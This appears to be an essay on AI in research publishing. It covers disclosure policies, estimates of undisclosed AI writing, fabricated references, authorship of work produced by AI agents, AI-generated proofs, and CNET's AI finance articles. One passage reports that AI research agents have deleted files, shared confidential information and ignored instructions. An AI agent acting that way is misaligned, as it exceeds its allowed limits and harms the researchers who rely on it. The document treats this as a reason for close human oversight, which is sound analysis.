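Journals have mostly treated AI tools as they treat medical writers, allowing authors to use them if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Publishing* (Goldberg, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) observes that most medical journals now have a general statement on AI, focused mainly on disclosure. But most authors who use AI apparently do not disclose it, and some do not check what it wrote.

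### What authors must disclose and check

Section V of ICMJE's recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, tells authors, peer reviewers and editors to disclose which AI tool they used and for what purpose. Authors must also review anything AI helped generate and make sure it is accurate, but they do not have to state who reviewed it or how.

The publisher PLOS requires authors to describe AI's contribution in a dedicated part of the Methods section, or in the Acknowledgements if the article has no Methods. According to Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*, they must name the tools, identify the parts of the article that the tools affected, and explain how they validated the output. Manusights, which like Enago sells services to authors, adds that authors are responsible for the accuracy of references and descriptions of methods, and that the article's statements must represent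 their own ideas. PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* reports that the publisher clarified its disclosure requirements in 2026, and PLOS Medicine (2026) explained the updates in an editorial on 2 December.

The JAMA Network's August 2026 guidance, summarised in RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), bars authors from using AI to generate or format references, draft opinion pieces or letters to the editor, or help them answer peer reviewers. Authors may use AI to prepare other manuscripts, search the literature or translate, but they must verify the result. They must also give the software's name, version and maker in the acknowledgements, with the dates and a description of how they used it. Grammar and spelling checks need no disclosure. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the principle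 behind these rules, that authors "must be responsible for the accuracy of all content".

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires a separate AI declaration in the manuscript and tells authors to check for factual errors and bias. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* allows journals to ask authors for their prompts and the AI's output. An editor could examine these, but would have to take a declaration alone on trust.

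### How many authors disclose AI use

Two research letters in JAMA counted declarations of AI use. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that 5.7% disclosed AI use. Earlier studies had put actual use at between 28% and 76%. The other letter, by Roy Perlis and colleagues, covered more than 105,000 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals between August 2023 and October 2025 and found that 3.3% disclosed AI use. The rate rose from 1.7% to 6.0% over that period, according to MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

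Both publishers required authors to answer a question about AI. An author who used AI in a way the question covered and did not report it gave an inaccurate answer, which is more than forgetting to add an acknowledgement. "We simply have to trust authors to be honest," Perlis told MedPage Today. He believes authors underreport their use of AI.

Most authors who disclosed AI use described modest help. In the JAMA Network journals, 68% of the declared uses were for correcting or refining language and 5.5% were for drafting. In the BMJ journals, 87% of disclosing authors said they had used AI to improve their writing.

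### Estimating AI use from excess words

Researchers can estimate how many authors used AI without asking them, because chatbots overuse certain words. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted a method for estimating deaths in a pandemic, in which researchers compare the number of deaths with the number they would expect from earlier years. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) They applied it to 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research:

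1. For each word, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained it at least once.
2. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict the share for 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so AI had little chance to affect those earlier years.
3. They subtracted the predicted share from the actual one. For the word "potential", the actual share was 5.2 percentage points higher.
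4. They separated words that reflect style from words that reflect a topic. "Covid" became common because researchers had a new disease to study, but no new subject explains why "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted.
5. They repeated the subtraction for sets of style words, counting every abstract that contained at least one word from the set.

Kobak and colleagues found an excess of 13.4 percentage points using a set of ten common words, and 13.6 using a separate set of 291 rarer words. They averaged the two and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

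This is a minimum because many AI-edited abstracts do not add to the excess. Suppose the old trend predicts that 330 of 1,000 abstracts will contain the word "these", but 500 do. If people's own habits have not changed, AI must have added the word to the extra 170, so it edited at least that many. It may also have edited abstracts without adding "these", or abstracts that already contained it, and those are not counted in the 170.

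The percentages in this example are real figures for December 2025 from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, who also found a way to raise the minimum. Let β be the share of abstracts that AI helped write, p the share of human-written abstracts that contain the word, and r the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. The share of all abstracts that contain it, q, is then

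q = (1 − β)p + βr, which gives β = (q − p) / (r − p).

Nobody can observe r directly, but it cannot exceed 1. Setting r to 1 gives the smallest possible β, (q − p) / (1 − p). For the word "these", this is 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. If only two-thirds of AI-assisted abstracts contained "these", β would be about 50%.

Holzwarth and colleagues wanted an estimate rather than a minimum, so they used a set of words large enough that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one, which brings r close to 1. They applied it to about 1.2 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles. They estimated that 77% of papers from 2025, and 89% of those from December, showed signs of AI help.

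### How reliable the estimate is

Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points. But they gave the simulation the correct word frequencies for human writing, so it could not test the assumption that seems most likely to fail, that people's own vocabulary has followed its old trend. People may have picked up words from AI-written texts or learned to avoid them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) calls even the simpler calculation a "conditional lower bound" because it depends on such assumptions.

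Large word sets make the result more sensitive to such changes. In a comparison of countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used 251 words and found at least one of them in about 95% of papers from 2025. They estimated that 68% of the papers involved AI use, which implies that about 84% would have contained at least one of the words without AI. If the true figure were 90%, because people had adopted some of the words themselves, the same formula would put AI use at only 50%.

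Other evidence makes an error that large less likely. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70% of respondents said in mid-2025 that they used AI to help with writing. The 89% figure may be off by more than its official margin of error, but most biomedical authors probably use AI.

The estimate includes papers whose authors used AI to polish one paragraph, as well as any that an AI research agent wrote from start to finish. In a spring 2024 *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Those figures are old for this field. By December 2025, signs of AI help were about twice as common in Discussion passages (68%) as in Methods passages of the same length (32%). Authors interpret their results in the Discussion, so rewording there can more easily change a paper's message.

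| | 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, BMJ journals | 5.7% (April–November) | – |
| Disclosed, JAMA Network journals | – | 6.0% (October) |
| Estimated, abstracts in PubMed Central | 31% | 68% (December) |
| Estimated, full papers in PubMed Central | 52% | 89% (December) |

The rows cover different papers, since the journals counted submissions and the archive holds published articles. Some authors also used AI only in ways they did not need to disclose. But these factors seem too small to explain the gap. Britain had the lowest estimate of the 20 countries compared, and even there about 28% of papers from 2025 showed signs of AI help. The highest estimates were for South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%). In an earlier count that ran to May 2025, *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis and colleagues found that Taiwanese authors disclosed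 AI use most often, but in only 7.2% of their manuscripts.

### Why word counts cannot convict one paper

A rise in certain words across thousands of papers does not identify the papers that AI helped write. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that "crucial" appeared in 3.3% of abstracts in 2021 and 7.9% in 2025 in journals from the publisher MDPI. If an editor questioned every author who used the word in an abstract in 2025, about four in ten would probably have used it without AI.

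A rarer word is stronger evidence of AI help. "Underscores" rose from 0.1% of abstracts to 1.9%, so nearly all of its recent uses are excess. But about 98% of abstracts do not contain it, and these must include most of the abstracts that AI helped write. An editor who relied on such words would miss nearly everyone who used AI and still wrongly accuse a few people who did not.

Authors can also delete the words that suggest AI use. "Crucial" fell from 9.9% of abstracts in 2024 to 7.9% in 2025, perhaps because it became known as a sign of AI or because newer models use it less. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. If so, an editor who judged papers by their vocabulary would be more likely to catch authors who write in a second language, for whom AI editing is especially useful. Even proof that AI had edited a paper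 would not show whether the authors had reviewed the result.

### Why authors stay silent

Some authors may not know what they have to disclose. JAMA exempts spelling checks, while many authors declare language refinement, but the two are hard to separate when one chatbot does both in one step. The BMJ group's letter mentions both this uncertainty and deliberate omission. According to RheumNow, other authors fear that editors will judge their manuscripts less fairly if they disclose AI use.

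Experiments suggest that this fear is reasonable. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. The effect appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a journal cannot remove it by requiring everyone to disclose. The experiments tested trust in professors, analysts and investment funds, among others, but not in authors submitting papers, so they cannot show how strongly editors react.

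In the JAMA Network journals, authors disclosed AI use more often in manuscripts that editors rejected before peer review, or that the authors withdrew, than in those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Disclosure was also more common among authors from countries where English is not an official language and among people who wrote letters and opinion pieces. Their manuscripts may fare differently for other reasons, so the pattern does not establish that editors penalised disclosure. Still, authors who hear of it may decide not to disclose their use of AI.

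Authors therefore have an incentive not to disclose AI use. Disclosure risks some loss of trust, and editors can rarely prove that AI helped with a particular text, so there is little risk in concealing it.

### References to papers that do not exist

A chatbot may supply a plausible reference to an article that does not exist. This kind of error, called a hallucinated reference, does leave evidence in an individual paper. Anyone who tried to look up the article would soon become suspicious, so if the reference reaches print, either no author, peer reviewer or editor looked it up, or someone did and let it stand.

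In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before or without journal review. They searched for each title in large databases and then in Google Scholar. A small share of titles had failed to match even before chatbots, because of misprints and obscure sources, so they counted only the increase above that share. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. Projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

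Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues instead looked for individual fabricated references in biomedical papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports 4,046 of them in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

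The two audits differ widely on how many papers are affected. Topaz's team found one in 458, or about 0.2%, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every collection. Topaz's team probably missed many fabricated references, because they left out references without a standard identifier, and an invented paper often has none. Practical Neurology notes that they measured how often their flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they failed to flag. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical excess, so it does not show which references are false. Both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024.

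In *Testing Our Foundations* (September 2026), computing education researchers reported a smaller but firmer count. They checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. One reference combined a real title with a list of prominent scholars who had not written the paper. A search by title alone, like Zhao and colleagues', would have missed the error. Companies that sell AI detectors have also published counts, but they benefit from large numbers, so their lists are best used as leads to check.

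AI may not have invented every fabricated reference, since some could come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. But most affected papers do not appear to be entirely fake. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the papers his team identified had only one or two fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues likewise found many otherwise ordinary papers with a few false references each. False references were much more common in papers with one author or a small team, perhaps because a larger team is more likely to include someone who knows the literature or checks the list.

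A fabricated reference is weaker evidence about the rest of the paper. A clinician may have checked every patient record and then let a chatbot fill in the background. But she has still cited an article she cannot have read, so readers have reason to wonder which other sentences she approved in the same way.

Review catches few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of hallucinated references in submissions to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained. Authors, peer reviewers and editors had all had another chance to notice them, and a database search is usually enough to catch one. Noticing that a real article does not support the sentence citing it takes much more work, and nobody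 yet has a reliable way to count such cases.

### What editors did about them

Topaz's team found that, by February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers already in print. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends submissions with suspect references back to their authors, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of such references. PLOS was exploring a screening system for all its journals. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

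Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of JAMA and JAMA Pediatrics, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors accept responsibility for everything in a paper and that retractions would make others check more carefully. Topaz and David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, think retraction should depend on how much the paper relies on the reference. In one paper that Topaz's team found, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

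Resnik and Topaz have the better argument for trial reports, because retracting sound data over one false reference in the introduction would harm readers. Their rule should be much stricter for review articles, which are useful only if the authors have read the research they summarise. Reviews also had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers in Topaz's audit. When correcting either kind of paper, the editor should delete the false reference and also ask the authors to confirm that they have read the others.

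### AI tools compared with medical writers

Goldberg and colleagues compare some uses of AI to getting help from a librarian, an editor or a medical writer. The comparison is a good guide for authors, who can direct a chatbot's drafts as closely as the medical writers' associations expect them to direct those of a medical writer.

The comparison works less well for disclosure. When a paper names a medical writer and the drug company that paid her, readers learn about an interest that may have influenced the argument. Wyeth's hormone reviews hid such an interest. The maker of a chatbot usually has no stake in which treatment for hot flashes is best, so readers learn little about bias from the tool's name. If a drug company used the chatbot to draft the article for an academic, readers would still need to know about the company.

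When a paper is written with AI help, readers mainly need to know whether anyone checked the text. A professional writer who invented a reference would risk her career, so an academic who signed her draft unread could at least expect her to have looked up the sources. If an author signs a chatbot's draft unread, perhaps nobody has checked it.

Most disclosures leave out whether the author checked the AI's work. RheumNow's summary of the JAMA rules carries a note that its author used AI to research and organise the content and "maintains responsibility for its accuracy". Readers cannot tell from this whether the author compared the summary with JAMA's policy. The phrase "editorial assistance" in the Wyeth articles was similarly vague.

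Disclosure still has some value. Perlis argues that it makes authors think, at least briefly, about their responsibility for the content. PLOS's requirement that authors explain how they validated the output is more useful, because they have to describe their review. An author might write that a chatbot drafted the Discussion and that she then compared each cited study with the sentence citing it. An editor could question her about that claim, and a fabricated reference would show it was false. As AI use becomes nearly universal, readers learn less from a bare statement that the authors used AI.

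## Research produced by AI: who can honestly sign it

A researcher who uses a chatbot to write up her own study knows what she did and can check the draft against it. She is less able to do this if an AI research agent, a system that carries out several steps of research by itself, also designed the experiments and analysed the results. Journals do not accept AI systems as authors, so a person has to sign the paper, and sometimes nobody involved has done enough of the work to deserve authorship.

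### How an AI research agent produces a paper

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) imagine a scientist who assigned a project to an AI agent two weeks ago. Since then the agent has planned the work, searched databases, directed other agents and laboratory robots, analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist reads the draft, likes it, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it to a journal.

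The scientist could have intervened earlier, when the agent formed its hypothesis, designed the experiments or interpreted the results. The organisers of Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, asked authors how much of the work people had done at each of these stages and in the writing. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the conference was the first venue to require AI authorship. An AI system had to be the first author of every paper, and people could be co-authors.

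*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48. The authors said AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, compared with 14.9% of accepted papers. The organisers take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement, but the difference amounts to only about four accepted papers. AI did most of the work at every stage in almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

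People contributed more to the hypotheses and experimental designs, and left more of the data analysis and writing to AI. This division is risky because a reader can judge a hypothesis from the finished paper but often cannot see a mistake in the analysis. The organisers also ran a program that searched the web for every reference. It found a match for all the references in 111 papers (44%) and flagged at least one reference in each of the others. Some of the flagged references may be real but obscure, but the human co-authors could have run the same search before submitting.

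Three AI systems reviewed every submission, and human experts read only the 79 highest-scoring ones. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable ones. These models are now more than a year old, but the example is a reason not to count one AI system's approval of another's paper as a substantive review.

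Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2026), in *Project Rachel*, went further and invented an academic called Rachel So, whose name is an anagram of "e-scholar". They chose AI in academic publishing as her field because mistakes there would do little harm. At first, a script sent each topic to a program that summarises research literature, collected the text and citations, and formatted them as a paper. Later they used an agent built on Claude 4.5. They put the papers on an ordinary web server because journals and preprint servers would not accept an AI author. Google Scholar listed the papers.

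Within six months, a student had cited Rachel So in a bachelor's thesis and the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* had invited "her" to review a manuscript. Every paper described Rachel So as "an AI scientist", but the editor apparently did not know this. Monperrus and colleagues declined the invitation without telling the editor, so they could continue the experiment.

They also used Claude to draft parts of their own report, and state that they reviewed and approved everything it generated. The report credits Rachel So with 13 papers, but the list directly above that sentence has 16. Someone may have extended the list without updating the text, so the error may not have come from the AI. Still, three people took full responsibility for the manuscript and missed an error that counting the list would have revealed.

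A physics paper from February 2026 is a better example of human checking. It gives a formula for the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. According to the paper's own account, which Roberts (2026) quoted in an online forum for mathematicians, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked the result by hand using an established method of calculation, and showed that it met several conditions that were not obvious from the formula itself. One of them, Andrew Strominger, had earlier found that ChatGPT's answers sounded clever but did not survive scrutiny, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Although the physicists had not come up with the formula or the proof, they could test the result without relying on the AI's reasoning.

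### The senior-author argument

*Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues that a person can be the author of a paper drafted entirely by AI. It compares two professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and some references, and asks him for a draft. She evaluates it carefully and requests changes, which he makes. She then checks the argument and citations again and signs as senior author, without having written a word. Jones does the same with an AI system instead of a postdoc, discloses this, and signs as the only author.

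The argument has two premises:

1. Smith counts as an author, although she wrote none of the text.
2. Jones contributed the same things as Smith, so she must count as one too if Smith does.

It follows that Jones is an author. One could avoid this conclusion by denying that Smith is an author, but many senior researchers work as she does. If every author had to write some of the text, thousands of people would also lose their credit for a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination. That paper had more than 15,000 co-authors, many of whom collected or interpreted data. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that either Jones counts as an author or the present criteria need revising, which would probably disqualify many human authors. They do not claim that researchers should work as Jones does, and they leave open whether the AI is also an author.

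### Replies to the argument

The second premise is easier to attack. Smith's postdoc is competent, has examined the evidence himself, and can explain his choices. Like a medical writer, he also has a career to lose. If Smith and Jones review their drafts equally carefully, they contribute the same amount, but Jones has less reason to believe her paper is right because only she has checked it, while both Smith and his postdoc have checked his.

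Hurshman and colleagues largely accept this. They say Jones probably has to examine her draft more critically than Smith does, and may have to vouch for every part of it. If she manages this, they add, she may be more of an author than Smith. That seems right, but it makes their conclusion less permissive than it first appears, because someone who signs an AI draft alone has to check it more thoroughly than a senior author usually does.

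Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, challenges the assumption that authors must answer for the whole paper. Many scientists already sign papers they cannot fully judge. He suggests that journals could drop responsibility as a condition of authorship, keep it and substantially change current practice, or require each author to answer only for their own intellectual contribution. The last option works well for a team of people, because together they can answer for the whole paper. In Jones's case, it would leave nobody to answer for the parts the AI contributed.

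Resnik and colleagues consider cases in which the person did much less than Jones. If an agent does nearly all the research and a scientist only reads the paper and suggests minor changes, the paper may have no eligible author. Some commentators would name the agent as the author. Resnik and colleagues reply that an agent cannot take responsibility, so people should contribute more from the beginning. Failing that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment. This is better than just naming the agent in the byline, because it adds a check that the reader needs.

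Pennock, one of the three, argued separately in *AI and Responsible Authorship* that a responsible author's main task is to authorise a paper as a fair representation of the evidence, and that writing the text matters less. By that standard, Jones can be an author if she has examined the evidence, so Hurshman and colleagues are right that authorship does not require writing the text. But they assume that Jones reviews the draft carefully, which is the step real authors can most easily skip. They concede that pressure to publish may lead some researchers to skip it, and that relying on AI may weaken the skills a reviewer needs.

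### Overseeing, disclosing and answering

Resnik and colleagues assign three duties to people who use research agents. The first is to oversee the agent throughout the project, as they would a graduate student who will make some mistakes and need critical feedback. One objection is that this defeats the purpose of an agent that works independently. Resnik and colleagues answer that agents have deleted files, shared confidential information and ignored instructions, so close supervision is worth the lost time at this early stage. They accept that some routine work, such as screening molecules, may eventually need less supervision.

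The second duty is to disclose what the agent did, which many journals already require in some form. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) lists seven lemmas and propositions proved using GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a sceptical reader knows which proofs to examine first. The mathematicians say they had the AI-generated material produced one piece at a time and reviewed each piece carefully.

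*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of mathematical proof and peer review, includes a note saying that Claude agents helped with the literature search, drafting and checking, and that other language models reviewed the drafts. The author clearly accepts the blame for mistakes, writing that "the argument, the judgements, and any errors are mine", but readers cannot tell from the note which sources a person opened.

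The third duty is to answer for the research after publication, by responding to questions, sharing data, correcting errors and facing any accusation of misconduct. Resnik and colleagues compare an AI agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent is to blame for failing to supervise. The researchers argue that using AI for research without reviewing its output is reckless, and US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness. They admit that charging a scientist with misconduct over something an agent did would be unprecedented.

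Nobody would answer for the agent's fabrications if the scientist did not, so the scientist should be held fully responsible, even if this seems harsh. A professor is not usually held fully responsible for a student's fraud, but in that case the university can discipline the student. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes a proposal for institutions to employ specialists who validate AI output. Such a specialist could be the second competent reader that Jones's paper lacks.

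### Three signatories and the ICMJE criteria

The four ICMJE criteria give different results for three people who might sign a text they did not write. The first is a guest author, a professor who receives a finished review from a drug company, corrects one sentence without looking up any of the studies, and signs. The second is Smith. The third is a researcher who gives an AI agent a topic, reads its paper once without opening the references, and submits it under his name.

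| ICMJE criterion | Guest author of a company review | Senior author (Smith) | User who submits an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Drafting or critical review | No | Yes | No |
| Final approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement to be accountable | Yes, but depends on the company for answers | Yes, and can ask her postdoc | Yes, but has nobody to ask |

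**Contribution.** The company had settled the paper's question, evidence and message before the guest author saw the draft. Smith supplied the thesis and structure, and the AI user supplied only a topic. The ICMJE does not define how much contribution counts as "substantial", but a topic alone seems too little, because an editor who commissions a review also chooses its topic and does not become its author.

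The guest author fails on critical review because she never compared the draft with the studies it describes, not because she changed only one sentence. The AI user didn't make that comparison either, so he would not have noticed an invented reference. Smith checked both the argument and the citations.

**Approval.** All three approved the text, so this criterion does little to distinguish them. Even after the guest author approves, a company can still make the final decision on whether to submit, as Wyeth did.

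**Accountability.** All three can agree to be accountable by ticking a box. If a reader later asks why the paper left out an important study, the guest author has to ask the company, which may prefer not to explain. Smith can ask her postdoc. The AI user can ask the agent, but it may produce a plausible reason that has little to do with how it chose the studies. Unless he kept a record of its work, he would have to repeat the search himself.

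The AI user is therefore much closer to the guest author than to Smith. He could still become an author if, like Jones, he shaped the argument, opened the references and checked the analysis before submitting. An editor would receive similar forms either way and would struggle to tell whether he had done this.

### AI proofs and human readers

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the work of checking a proof, and anyone with the files can repeat that part. AI systems produced several major proofs in the autumn of 2026, and people took on different amounts of responsibility for them.

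One proof concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers contains three that add up to zero. The standard methods take roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers, and many researchers had assumed that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents one that takes about n^1.9992 steps. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead, with no human input during the session. Anthropic then showed the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement.

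Before signing the proof, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the argument, supplied references and extended the result to a related problem. The model had reinvented results that it could have cited, used unnecessarily difficult algebra and omitted many references. They explain in the paper that the model found the original algorithm, so readers know that they are vouching for the exposition and the additions, and not claiming the discovery.

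Anthropic used a model to certify the main results in Lean only after the writing was finished. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. If the program works correctly and the proof file contains no unproved assumptions, the stated theorem is true, regardless of whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof or whether anyone has read it.

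However, Lean cannot check whether the stated theorem is the one people care about. Suppose someone sets out to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" so loosely that every odd number qualifies. The theorem is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid under that definition. Study 329 had a similar problem, since the arithmetic behind its favourable results was correct but the measures were not the planned ones.

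This problem arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, exists in a precise sense. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. Lausson (2026) reported in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve* that nine mathematicians objected to the secrecy and demanded the proof's immediate release. The version written for human readers ran to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson's later article, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

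Because the computer had checked every step, the committee could focus on whether the definitions and the theorem matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof agreed with the written version. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. Without those tests, a valid proof might have been used to support a slightly stronger claim than the theorem justified.

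They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. Lean could not have detected this, because references do not affect whether a proof is valid. Credit still matters to the mathematicians whose ideas made the result possible, and to readers who want to know how much of it is new.

OpenAI's September proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It dealt with a version that has an added force and is easier than the famous prize problem, and it came with a Lean certificate of about 230,000 lines. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records disputes over credit for the proof and over whether its formal statement captured the informal one.

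The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been putting drafts of his work with Levent Alpöge into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them and got no answer. He said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the drafts and that he was not accusing anyone. Settling that question would take records of the model's training and of what its agents read, since a formal check cannot settle it.

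A valid proof may also leave people without an explanation. In November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. It consists of a four-page note and a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines. Nobody can read the file in full, though a computer can confirm the result. With 3SUM, people quickly made progress on the explanation. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a different algorithm whose full solution takes about five pages. It credits Anthropic with finding the first algorithm and Alman and Vassilevska Williams with reporting it.

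Another option is to publish without any human signature. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts under the company's name, about half of them unverified at the time. This gives readers more work, but it doesn't falsely reassure them with the name of a professor who hasn't examined the proof. A company can also correct or withdraw a manuscript, whereas an AI system named as the author could not be held accountable for it.

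The Yang–Mills committee eventually did something similar with the material it had not yet reviewed. On 25 November it released everything it still held from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about.

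## Claims of human review in news and reports, and the EU rule that rewards them

The Yang–Mills committee told readers which material nobody had assessed. Publishers of AI-written news and reports more often promise, or let readers assume, that a person has checked everything. Since August 2026, European Union law has let publishers leave the AI label off a text that a person has reviewed. In two earlier cases, at the news site CNET and the consulting firm Deloitte, outsiders found errors that a reviewer should have caught, which suggests that promises of human review are not always reliable.

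### CNET's finance articles

In November 2022 the personal-finance team at CNET, an American technology news site, began using an in-house AI tool to draft short explainers such as "What Is Compound Interest?" Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the tool's drafts. CNET defended the practice after the website Futurism revealed it in January 2023. beSpacific's *CNET Is Experimenting With an AI Assist. Here's Why* quotes CNET's statement that every article "is reviewed, fact-checked and edited by an editor with topical expertise" before publication.

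Many readers would not have known that AI had written anything. The articles carried the byline "CNET Money Staff", and according to The Verge, readers saw a note about the AI tool only if they clicked around.

After someone pointed out factual errors in one article, the finance team audited all 77. CNET then reported that a small number needed substantial correction, while others had minor problems such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names and vague wording. CNET gave no total, but Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* put the number corrected at 41, or 53%.

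The best-known error was in the article on compound interest. CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* quotes the correction, which says an earlier version had a saver earning $10,300 in a year on a deposit of $10,000 at 3% interest. The saver would actually earn $300. CNET's editor could have caught this from the text alone, by reading attentively with a basic knowledge of the subject, whereas the signatories of the company trials lacked the evidence to find what was wrong.

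Some articles also contained phrases that closely resembled other publishers' work. CNET said that in a handful of cases, either the editor had not used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed the copying. CNET was therefore unsure whether its editors had properly completed a standard step in reviewing at least some articles.

Editors may have read all 41 articles that CNET corrected, because even a careful reader can overlook a missing word in a company's name. Articles by human writers would also have contained mistakes, but CNET did not audit a comparable set of them. However, the team that published the corrected articles also did the audit. Its editors found the errors when they looked for them, so the first review must have been less thorough than the second.

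Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction* reports that CNET said it was checking for other inaccuracies that had got through editing, "as humans make mistakes, too". Humans do make mistakes, but CNET had offered human editing as the safeguard against its AI tool's mistakes.

CNET's owner, Red Ventures, had little financial reason to pay for careful checking. The Verge describes a business that published articles designed to rank highly in Google searches and earned a commission when readers signed up for a credit card. Estimates of the commission ranged from about $250 to $900 per card. An article could earn this money whether or not it was accurate, and every hour of fact-checking reduced the savings from using AI. This doesn't prove that anyone told editors to hurry, but it helps explain light editing.

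CNET's own staff sometimes could not tell which articles AI had written. Bankrate, another Red Ventures site, published an article under a human writer's name and later published the same content under an AI byline. If AI also wrote the original version, the named writer was much like a guest author.

CNET paused the tool, shortened the articles' byline to "CNET Money", let readers see the note about AI without hovering over the byline, and named the editor beside it. Naming the editor was probably the most useful change, because readers could see who claimed to have checked the article and blame that person for errors.

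### Deloitte's welfare report

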